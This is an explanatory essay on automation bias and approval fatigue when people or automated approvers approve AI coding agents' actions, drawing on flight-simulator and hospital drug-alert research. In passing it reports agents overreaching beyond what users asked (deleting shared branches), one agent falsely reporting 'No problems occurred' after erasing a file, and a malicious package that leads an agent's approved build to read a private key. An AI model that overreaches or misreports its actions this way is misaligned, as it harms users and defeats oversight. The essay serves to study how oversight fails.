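# Automation bias and responsibility when AI systems, not users, approve actions

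## What an approval prompt does, and how people come to rely on machines

An approval prompt is a question that pauses a program until the user allows or refuses its next action. Phones show one when an app wants the user's location, and computers show one when an installer wants to change system files. Software developers may now answer dozens or hundreds a day from AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, rather than only producing text. In 2026, some companies began using automated approvers, which are programs or models that allow or block actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced this change for one widely used coding agent. How much the change matters depends on what approval prompts did when people answered them, and on how repeated requests to approve a mostly reliable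 machine's actions affect people's attention.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user has asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. Codex responds with "Would you like to run the following command?" and a dense string of shell code. The code checks that the file exists, stops with an error if it does not, edits the file in place with sed, and then searches the file to display the result. One option lets the user approve the command and stop being asked about this kind of edit. Suppose a tired developer sees this prompt after sixty others, all of them harmless. She recognises the general shape of the command and clicks "allow". The command makes the change she wanted, so she was right to approve it, but she could not have explained why.

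### Four jobs in one question

The prompt in that scene is meant to prevent harm, inform the user, record her consent and show who decided. A single click can serve some of these purposes but not others.

Stopping harm is the obvious one. Until the user answers, nothing runs, and with agents the pause is worth having because the damage often lasts. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing the files they could reach. Where a report made clear whether the user could undo the harm, 40% of the cases were beyond recovery in whole or in part. (People file reports about disasters and not about uneventful afternoons, so the collection gives no idea how often agents cause damage.)

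Most prompts inform users poorly because they show a command but not its effect. Approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code the script contains, though the request looks routine. Zhong and colleagues also describe an agent that requests approval to build a project with the everyday command `cargo build` when the project includes a malicious outside package. The build silently reads the private key the user needs to log in to other machines, and the prompt contains no sign of this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the designs in use and finds that most prompts in actual products show a raw command on a single line. Some show even less, only the question "Allow this action?" Richer displays, such as a view of which lines of a file will change, mostly accompany file edits, whose results the user could have inspected afterwards anyway.

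Developers are used to checking code, but an action may leave no trace in it. A command can delete data or expose a password even when the finished program looks perfect. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

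When a user approves a prompt, she also gives consent, which covers only certain actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel copies of a project. The agent listed branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised is called overreach. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had seen agents do more than they had asked while staying inside every permission boundary. Choosing "don't ask again" makes it even harder to tell what the user has consented to, because she approves an open-ended set of later commands along with the one she can see.

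Finally, the click records that a person allowed the action, and a manager, an insurer or a court can later point to that record. This is the only one of the prompt's four jobs that doesn't depend on the user's attention, because the record looks the same whether she studied the command for a minute or approved it in half a second.

### Trusting the aid and tuning out the alarm

Researchers distinguish automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid without seeking or weighing other evidence, from complacency, which is reduced checking of an automated system that has usually worked. The resulting mistakes take two forms. A commission error means doing the wrong thing because the aid advised it, as when a developer approves a deletion because the agent proposed it. An omission error means missing a problem because the aid did not report it. One agent in the collection of Zhong and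 colleagues reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file, and a user who stopped checking because of that message would have made an omission error. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so an agent's silence is generally weak evidence that its actions caused no problems.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found both complacency and automation bias in novices and experts alike. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and training, instructions and teamwork did not prevent automation bias. Complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated task for people's attention. A developer who sets an agent running so that she can work on something else creates the same conditions.

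Checking less can be reasonable, because a person who verified every output of a dependable machine would waste most of the day. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to account for this by working out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation, then assigning a penalty to each participant's departures from it. The general idea is sound even where the right amount of checking is hard to calculate, because calling someone complacent is a criticism and requires a standard for how much checking the stakes justified.

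The other group of terms concerns repetition. Habituation is the fading of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Alert fatigue is a declining response to warnings after many have proved irrelevant. Approval fatigue is the same decline in response to approval prompts, which users start to accept without reading. It can also lead users to turn the prompts off. In 80 of the 290 file reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, which developers call "YOLO mode", to avoid answering hundreds of questions in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving just as easily as growing confidence in the agent.

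An approval prompt encourages both kinds of failure because it is both a warning and a recommendation. The warning is nearly always a false alarm and the agent making the recommendation is nearly always right, so with each harmless request people learn to ignore the warning and go along with the recommendation.

Airliners have crashed both when crews ignored alarms and when they relied on them too much. Early ground-proximity alarms went off so often without cause that crews came to ignore or disable them, and at least two accidents followed in which the warning was genuine. The alarm that sounds when a crew begins a takeoff with the wing flaps in the wrong position was so dependable that pilots relied on it. On two occasions it stayed silent, and crews attempted takeoffs with the flaps retracted and crashed with heavy loss of life. Ignoring an ordinary alarm and obeying it lead to different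 behaviour, but at an approval prompt, a user who has stopped noticing the warning and a user who trusts the agent's judgement both approve the action.

The closest cockpit equivalent to an agent's approval prompt is "management by consent", in which the automation proposes an action and the pilot can disallow it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents each while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In every descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the proposed action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to the system giving poor feedback and being hard to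 predict. These pilots were professionals doing a familiar task, and they faced a conflict in every descent. Someone approving shell commands usually goes much longer between faults, which seems unlikely to make the faults easier to notice.

### A thousand requests

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 3 are dangerous. A user who approves everything is right 99.7% of the time but catches none of the dangerous requests. She would score close to perfect on any measure that counts correct answers, because almost all the requests are harmless.

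Two other numbers describe her better. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that an approver, human or machine, lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that an approver blocks or questions. (Engineers call them the false-negative and false-positive rates.) Here are four imaginary users facing the same 1,000 requests:

| User | Approval rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
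| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 100% | 3 of 3 (100%) | 0 of 997 (0%) |
| Makes no mistakes | 99.7% | 0 of 3 (0%) | 0 of 997 (0%) |
| Reads, and refuses 2 dangerous and 28 harmless requests | 97% | 1 of 3 (33%) | 28 of 997 (2.8%) |
| Refuses 30 harmless requests without reading | 97% | 3 of 3 (100%) | 30 of 997 (3.0%) |

The approval rates of the careless user in the top row and the flawless user below her differ by 0.3 percentage points. The last two users have identical approval rates, although one stops most of the dangerous requests and the other stops none. The result in the bottom row is not unusual, since a user who refused 30 of the 1,000 requests at random would approve all three dangerous ones about 91% of the time.

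Anthropic has reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of requests in one account and 97% in a later one. The company takes the later figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but grants that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. That weakens much of the inference, because if fewer than 3 in 100 requests deserve a refusal, perfectly attentive users would approve more than 97% of them. Anthropic also points out that the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they are clearly able to say no. This is some evidence of reflexive approval, but people reject plans for being clumsy or irrelevant, and they have no such reason to refuse a request to list the files in a folder.

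Measuring whether people read approval prompts requires knowing which requests are dangerous and counting how many get approved. Anthropic did this by showing one plainly dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a practice environment and had no code of their own to lose, so the exact rates may not carry over to real work. The decline is harder to attribute to the practice setting, and it is consistent with approval fatigue.

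The same arithmetic applies to approval prompts. A tool that asks for approval of every action asks about all 997 harmless ones, so its false-alarm rate is 100%. Its user sees one dangerous request for every 332 harmless ones. If reading a request properly takes 20 seconds, reading them all takes about five and a half hours, or nearly two hours for each danger found. That is well worth the time if the danger is losing a company's customer records, but not if it is losing a scratch file.

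An automated approver changes what the person sees because, besides allowing or blocking an action, it can escalate the decision to her. Suppose one performs like the user in the third row and escalates its 30 doubtful cases. Two of them are dangerous, so one in fifteen of the requests she sees is a real problem, which makes them worth reading. The third dangerous action runs without anyone seeing the request. Any approver can lower its miss rate by questioning more actions, but an automated approver that escalates everything puts the person back in the position of the user who has already answered sixty prompts.

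### Approving before and watching after

A person can supervise a machine by approving each action beforehand, or by letting it act, watching what it does, and stepping in when something looks wrong. Immanuel Barshi, writing about automation in aviation, draws a similar distinction between a person "in the loop", who has direct control, and a person "on the loop", who supervises and must be ready to intervene. A developer who answers approval prompts falls between the two, because she controls whether each step happens but does not choose the step.

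Approving an agent's actions in advance differs most from watching it in what happens when the user does nothing. If the user stops paying attention, an agent that needs approval waits, while one that is only being watched carries on. Prior approval is therefore safer when the user has left the room, but it loses this advantage when she is present and approves by habit.

Watching lets the person see what happened instead of having to guess it from a command, but some effects cannot be undone. Deleted files may be recoverable from a backup, but a password cannot be taken back once an attacker has seen it. Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system around this difference. It holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user has reviewed them, and interrupts the user beforehand only for sensitive accesses, such as reading a private key. Most products are cruder. *Do User-Authored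 Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) summarises a survey by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and 5 commercial agents, which found that users must often choose between repeated approval and an automated review whose workings they cannot see.

Some users choose to move from approving each action to watching the agent. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. A user who answers fewer prompts may still be supervising the agent.

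### Four senses of "responsible"

When an approved action goes wrong, people ask who was responsible. "Responsible" can mean at least four things: that someone caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it, deserves blame for it, or owes compensation. Often all four are true of one person, but this is less common with AI agents.

If the key stolen by the malicious package lets an attacker copy a company's customer records, several parties helped cause the breach: the author of the package, the model that chose to run the build, the software around the model that let the command reach the key, and the developer who approved the command. Many real cases also have more than one cause. Of their 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues traced 168 to the model, 218 to the surrounding software and 105 to the user's part in approving, with many reports counted in more than one category.

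Someone else may have had the duty to prevent the theft, perhaps a security team responsible for vetting outside packages. Blame depends on what a person could reasonably have known or done, so it is hard to blame a developer much for approving an ordinary build command when the prompt showed nothing unusual. It would be easier to blame her if she had switched off all the prompts on a machine that held customer data. Compensation depends on contracts and statutes, so the company might owe its customers money even if nobody at the company deserved blame.

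A record of the click tends to hide these differences. It shows that the developer was one of the causes of the theft, but not that preventing it was her job, that she was at fault, or that she should pay.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the standard source for the worry that automation leaves people with the work they do worst. The paper is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from cockpits. Bainbridge argues that designers regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much as possible, leaving operators with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

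People are poorly suited to monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody must notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not effectively monitor equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Taking over from the automation is also hard, because skills fade without use and the operator needs them when the plant is behaving strangely.

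More recently, *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) supports her on attention. It reviews evidence from aviation, healthcare, industrial safety and security, and finds that attention declines rapidly whatever the person's expertise or motivation. Sharpe argues that systems should be designed around this limit because training and willpower do not remove it.

Bainbridge's half-hour limit does not transfer directly to approval prompts. It concerns a display on which almost nothing happens, and the developer who has already answered sixty prompts has the opposite problem. Two other observations in the paper fit the developer's situation better. One concerns a traditional remedy for inattention, making operators write down instrument readings at intervals. Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An approval prompt also forces a response,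 and the record of approvals likewise does not show that the person noticed what they were approving.

The other problem concerns judgement. A company may install an automatic system because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot retrace them in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her description fits a growing share of approval prompts as agents write commands that their users could not have written. It does not fit all of them, because a developer often knows things about her own project that the agent does not, such as which database holds live customer data.

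Bainbridge also wrote that, for an operator without the skill to take over, monitoring is one of the worst kinds of job. It is "very boring but very responsible", and it gives the operator no opportunity to acquire or keep the abilities that the responsibility demands.

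## Flight-simulator experiments on trusting an automated aid

Bainbridge based her argument on industrial plants and what psychologists already knew about attention. In the 1990s, researchers started testing the same worry in flight simulators, using automation they had set up to fail. They therefore knew when the automation was wrong and could count how often people noticed.

### Steady and unsteady automation

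In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation harms performance. Their participants did several flying tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine readings for faults. The automation occasionally failed, and participants were supposed to notice. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others.

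After about 20 minutes, people with steady automation were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people with unsteady automation. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the automation's steadiness made no difference. People therefore missed failures because they had other tasks and no recent reason to worry about the automation, not because the failures were hard to see.

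Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention may still hold for displays where less happens, since experimenters have to make failures fairly common in order to count them. The finding that people checked consistent automation less is awkward for product designers, who normally want consistency and won't make an agent erratic to keep its users alert.

### Eighty students and an aid that was usually right

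In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have noticed without it. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest account of the experiment.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button for each of 100 events, in which their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response, and the other half had only the map and gauges.

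The aid said nothing about six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on another six, so it was right 88 times out of 100. The experimenters warned the students who had it that it could fail in both ways, and told them that the other instruments were always accurate. A student who kept looking at the map and gauges could have caught every one of its mistakes. These were the average results:

| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
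| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission errors: events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Commission errors: wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none possible |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following about two thirds of its six wrong instructions even though the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

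The bottom row of the table shows, though, that users did better overall with the aid. They got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right, and about 6 fewer of the 12 on which the aid failed. If every event matters equally, the aid is worth using. It is not if the events on which it fails matter, on average, more than about 1.8 times as much as the others. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the experiment as a reason for "alarm bells" about cockpit design. That reaction is fair if the missed events are the ones that cause crashes, but the experiment could not show that they are.

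The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so blind faith in it doesn't explain their errors very well. In a questionnaire after the flights, students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map tended to be those who had made more errors. This is only a correlation, and students who had noticed themselves relying on the aid may have answered accordingly. Still, it suggests that people can hand responsibility for a task to a machine even when they doubt its accuracy.

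### A second person, a warning and the word "Verify"

Skitka reports an experiment that tested three remedies an organisation would probably consider for these errors: adding a second person, training people better and reminding them to check. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" flew and pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" shared responsibility for monitoring and also worked through a sheet of multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

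The experimenters told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and told others that they must. They taught the rest about automation bias, including omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and also told them to check. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. Only teaching students about the bias reduced commission errors. Students who had learned about it made 2.59 on average, compared with 3.31 for those told that they must check and 3.84 for those told that they could. The difference between "must" and "could" was too small to rule out chance. Working with a second person made no difference, and neither did the word "Verify". Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when they published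 the crew study in 2000.

The failure of "Verify" is relevant to approval prompts. The word appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so it didn't help the student decide which ones to doubt. An approval prompt that appears before every command has the same weakness. Unlike the word on the screen, the prompt forces a response, but people can respond without noticing what is in front of them, as Bainbridge remarked of written instrument readings.

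The result for pairs is easier to overstate because the co-pilot was also distracted, by arithmetic. People in the 1993 experiment monitored well when they had nothing else to do, so a second person with no other job might have caught more. Employing that person would be expensive, and it would only work for as long as they could stay interested.

Training had the best result here, but students who had just learned about commission errors still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. They flew minutes after the lesson, so the experiment didn't test whether the effect would last a month.

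### What people are accountable for

Another possible remedy is to hold people accountable for their performance. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested this with two different groups in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, and the title suggests the results were encouraging. Results with professional pilots were more mixed.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots qualified on computerised "glass" cockpits in simulated flights where the automation failed or misled them. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. In a post hoc analysis, however, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

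The comparison can't establish that a sense of responsibility works while an imposed duty doesn't, because the experimenters didn't assign pilots to feel accountable. Careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Professional pilots may also already have such a strong sense of duty that an experimenter can add little to it.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, compared the effects of holding students accountable for different things. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. Those accountable for responding quickly or keeping the joystick task on target did not show the same benefit. This makes sense if people focus on what they expect to be judged on. A developer whose manager asks only whether the feature is finished is accountable for finishing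 it, which gives her no reason to read approval prompts.

A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students search for targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but only among students who were not accountable for their performance. This suggests that accountability can make people more careful with a poor aid. But an aid that is wrong 40% of the time gives people many more errors to catch than a good coding agent does.

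Mosier and colleagues also observed that when pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see. This matters for working out responsibility afterwards, because a pilot who follows a false warning and later recalls other instruments agreeing with it will honestly describe a more careful check than he made. A user explaining why she approved a command last week could make the same mistake, and the log of her click would not show what she had checked.

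### Consenting to what they should have refused

In most of these experiments, the aid advised a person, who then acted. But in Olson and Sarter's experiment, Boeing 757 pilots had to consent before the automation acted. Other papers by the same researchers show more precisely where consent failed.

Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish two sorts of conflict between pilot and machine. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong. It might break a flight restriction or be impossible, such as an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or carries it out in an undesirable way.

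Pilots most often missed implementation conflicts, in which the automation did more than they expected. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example. In some flight computers, changing the landing runway also deletes the altitude limits already entered for the approach, on the assumption that a new runway needs a new descent. If the change is only to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to obey those limits. Because the pilot got the runway she asked for, she has no reason to check whether anything was deleted.

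Olson attributes this to how pilots monitor highly automated cockpits. They no longer scan all the instruments, but check particular readings to confirm that the automation is doing what they expect. This works well when an expected change fails to happen, because they are looking where it should appear, but an extra change appears somewhere they aren't looking. The same reasoning applies when an AI agent does more than it was asked to do. A user who asked for a file to be renamed will check the new name, but probably won't check whether the agent also emptied the folder next to it.

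Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page showing an error still missed it, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers.

Olson's review of the wider research also suggests that time pressure made detection worse because people in a hurry use less information, examine it more shallowly and tend to settle on a single strategy. He describes a 1999 simulator study in which one system loaded instructions from air traffic control straight into the aircraft's computers, so pilots didn't have to enter them. Pilots using it knew less about the aircraft's current state. They were also less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them, apparently because typing in the altitude had helped pilots notice it. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some of them started troubleshooting the autopilot, which they presumed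 was faulty.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that pilots who trusted air traffic control highly were worse at detecting conflicts, as one would expect, since the instructions came from the controllers. But low trust in the automation also went with worse detection, which suggests that trusting machines too much doesn't fully explain the missed conflicts. Olson puts more weight on the distrustful pilots' inability to predict what the automation would do. A pilot who distrusts a system without understanding it may not know what to check.

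This limits what anyone can infer from a pilot's consent. Olson describes a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which a person is responsible for a system but lacks the power to take every necessary action. Under management by consent, the pilot can refuse, but she may lack the knowledge that would give her a reason to.

### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, offers a single explanation for most of these results. It treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of how people distribute attention. People with several tasks and an apparently reliable aid shift attention away from the information that would reveal the aid's mistakes. They then miss problems the aid doesn't report and follow its wrong instructions without seeing the evidence against them.

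Someone whose attention is elsewhere can look straight at a gauge without taking in what it shows, so on this account telling her to look at it may not be enough. The account also includes a feedback loop. Because the aid is usually right, checking less usually has no bad consequences, and each uneventful hour makes it easier to check even less. Noticing a failure makes the person more likely to check.

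This explains why experience offers little protection. Experts are better at recognizing a wrong reading, but that helps only if they attend to it, and they have had more uneventful hours than novices. It also explains why a busy second crew member adds little. The review's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias needs a small qualification, because teaching students about the bias cut their commission errors by about a third. They still made many, and their omission errors did not change. Perhaps trained people remember to check the aid when it gives an instruction, but have no such reminder when it gives none.

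A rival explanation for commission errors is that people see the contrary evidence but discount it because they think the computer knows better. Skitka tested this by giving 70 students the evidence directly, so they didn't have to look for it. She asked them to imagine flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were and how far away the nearest airport was.

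The average choice was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), though some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. Students generally went with whichever source was more reliable, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in the simulator came from failing to check other information before acting. The accountability experiment of 2000 later led her and her colleagues to think that a belief in the superior judgement of automated aids also contributed to these errors.

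The difference matters for blame. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which a person follows an aid without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which she follows it despite knowing of that evidence. The article links the weak form to negligence. That seems right for the students, who could have glanced at a gauge. It is harder to apply to the pilots whose altitude limits disappeared, because evidence is only technically "readily available" if nothing prompts a person to look for it.

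### Is checking less a mistake?

Suppose an automated aid's instructions are wrong with probability *p*, following a wrong one does harm *L*, and checking takes time and attention *c*, measured in the same units as *L*. If a check always reveals a mistake, checking is worthwhile only when *pL* is greater than *c*. The aid in the 1999 experiment gave wrong instructions about 6% of the time, so checking one was worthwhile only if the effort was less than 6% of the harm from an error. With 3 dangerous requests in 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.3%. On this view, some of what researchers call complacency is a reasonable decision that occasionally turns out badly.

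Researchers' definitions have sometimes made the problem worse. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who ran a later simulator experiment with 120 non-pilots, define automation-induced complacency as an inability to detect an automation malfunction. By that definition, anyone who misses a malfunction is complacent, even if she divided her attention as well as anyone could. Parasuraman and colleagues' detection rates do not show that anyone checked too little, because people with other tasks may have been right to look at the engine readings less.

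The objection is weaker against the 1999 experiment. Students with the aid tracked the target with the joystick no better than students without it, and they reported working just as hard. If they had neglected the gauges to do something more valuable, the benefit should have appeared somewhere, most obviously in the tracking task. They may have saved some effort that the questionnaire missed, but there is no sign that they put it to use.

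Another difficulty is that in ordinary use a person has to estimate *p* from experience. If she has stopped checking, she will miss most of the mistakes that should raise her estimate. People chose sensibly in the engine story, but there Skitka supplied the reliability figures. Reliability can also change without notice when a company updates its software or gives an agent a harder job. Checking a sample of the aid's outputs is therefore useful even when any single check looks like a waste of time, because it shows whether the aid still deserves trust.

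*L* also varies, so a user can sensibly save her attention for high-stakes requests. But she can't do that when the automation does something unexpected, because she doesn't know the stakes have gone up.

### Students, simulators and real aircraft

Most of the precise error rates come from undergraduates who took part for course credit. They had little practice and nothing at stake, so the 65% rate at which they followed wrong instructions is a poor guide to how often a surgeon or a systems administrator would. But professional pilots made the same kinds of error in the studies by Mosier and colleagues and by Olson and Sarter, so inexperience cannot be the whole explanation. Research on doctors given faulty AI advice supports the same conclusion.

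Simulation could bias the results in either direction. People may take less care because nobody can die, or more care because they know someone is watching and suspect that the experimenter has planned a surprise. Faults were also far more frequent than in normal flying, at 12 in every 100 events for the students and one in every descent for Olson and Sarter's pilots. If the attention account is right, frequent failures should keep people more alert, so the experiments may understate how much people miss when a machine fails once a year.

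Accidents at least show that real danger does not reliably prevent these errors. Olson discusses the Boeing 757 that crashed on its way to Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Air traffic control had cleared the crew to fly directly to a navigation point called Rozo. Hurrying to prepare for an unplanned approach, they entered "R" into the flight computer, which selected a beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles away in the opposite direction from the landing. The computer could not flag the command as a possible mistake, and the aircraft began to turn round while descending among mountains. The crew took almost a minute to realise they were heading the wrong way, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

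## Hospitals: ignored drug alerts and over-trusted AI advice

Hospitals have years of records showing how doctors respond to automated warnings about real patients. While students and pilots in simulators often went along with a faulty machine, doctors dismiss most of the warnings they see, often for good reasons. But they also accept wrong diagnoses from AI systems, so a general distrust of machines can't explain why they dismiss warnings.

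### How an alert works

When a doctor enters a drug and dose into a hospital's electronic prescribing system, the software checks the order against a database of safety rules and the patient's record. If the dose is too high, or the drug interacts badly with another drug the patient takes, an alert interrupts the order. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert by confirming the order unchanged. Some systems let the doctor dismiss the alert with a click, while others require a password or a reason to override the most serious alerts.

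In 2003, doctors at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam complained to the leader of its prescribing project that the system raised too many useless alerts, and admitted that they often overrode them without reading them. The project leader later wrote a thesis about the problem, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009). It includes a 2006 review of 17 papers, which she co-wrote, that found doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The exception was serious overdose warnings, of which doctors at one hospital overrode only 27%.

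Override rates have stayed high. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated an overall override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

### When overriding is right

Overriding a useless alert is not an error. The patient may have taken the flagged drugs together for years, or there may be no better treatment and the doctor may plan to watch for side effects. Van der Sijs points out that obeying an alert can also be a mistake if it leads the doctor to cancel a drug the patient needs.

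*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies. In many of them, pharmacists or doctors checked patients' records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they approved ranged from 29.4% to 100% overall. It was at least 63.4% for allergy alerts, but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. The spread probably reflects differences in the alerts and the reviewers' standards, as well as in the care taken by the doctors who overrode the alerts.

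*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant drug interaction alerts, and clinicians accepted 40% of the rest. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. Some of the inappropriate overrides involved drug combinations that can damage the heart or cause a sharp fall in blood pressure.

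Other systems raise useless alerts far more often. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* (2022) found that only 7.3% of one system's alerts were clinically appropriate, so a doctor who ignored all of them would have been right about 93% of the time.

Most overrides do no visible harm. In three studies that van der Sijs reviewed, adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Two of those studies also measured preventable adverse events, which followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other. Even small percentages add up when alerts are this common. At 0.8%, a doctor who overrode 1,000 alerts a year would have eight preventable adverse events among her patients.

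*Study: Half of CDS prescription alert overrides are inappropriate*, published by Fierce Healthcare, describes a case from the journal *Pediatrics*. A two-year-old boy's record listed an allergy to sulfonamide antibiotics, and staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts while giving him other drugs. When a new allergy alert was added to his record, staff were so used to overriding alerts that they kept giving him an unsuitable drug. The confusion contributed to his decline, and he later died.

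### Too much work or too many repeats

Researchers usually blame high override rates on alert fatigue, but the term could mean that doctors have too much to sort through or that they have grown used to alerts they see repeatedly. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, these clinicians received roughly 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

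Clinicians who saw more patients or held more appointments accepted alerts about as often as the others. But for each additional reminder clinicians received per appointment, their likelihood of accepting any given reminder was 30% lower.

Clinicians also tended to accept fewer alerts when more of them were repeats. Ancker and colleagues counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders went with a 10% fall in acceptance. The pattern for drug alerts was similar but statistically weaker, since clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further.

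If familiarity were enough to cause fatigue, clinicians should respond well to a new reminder at first and less over time. Responses fell this way for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

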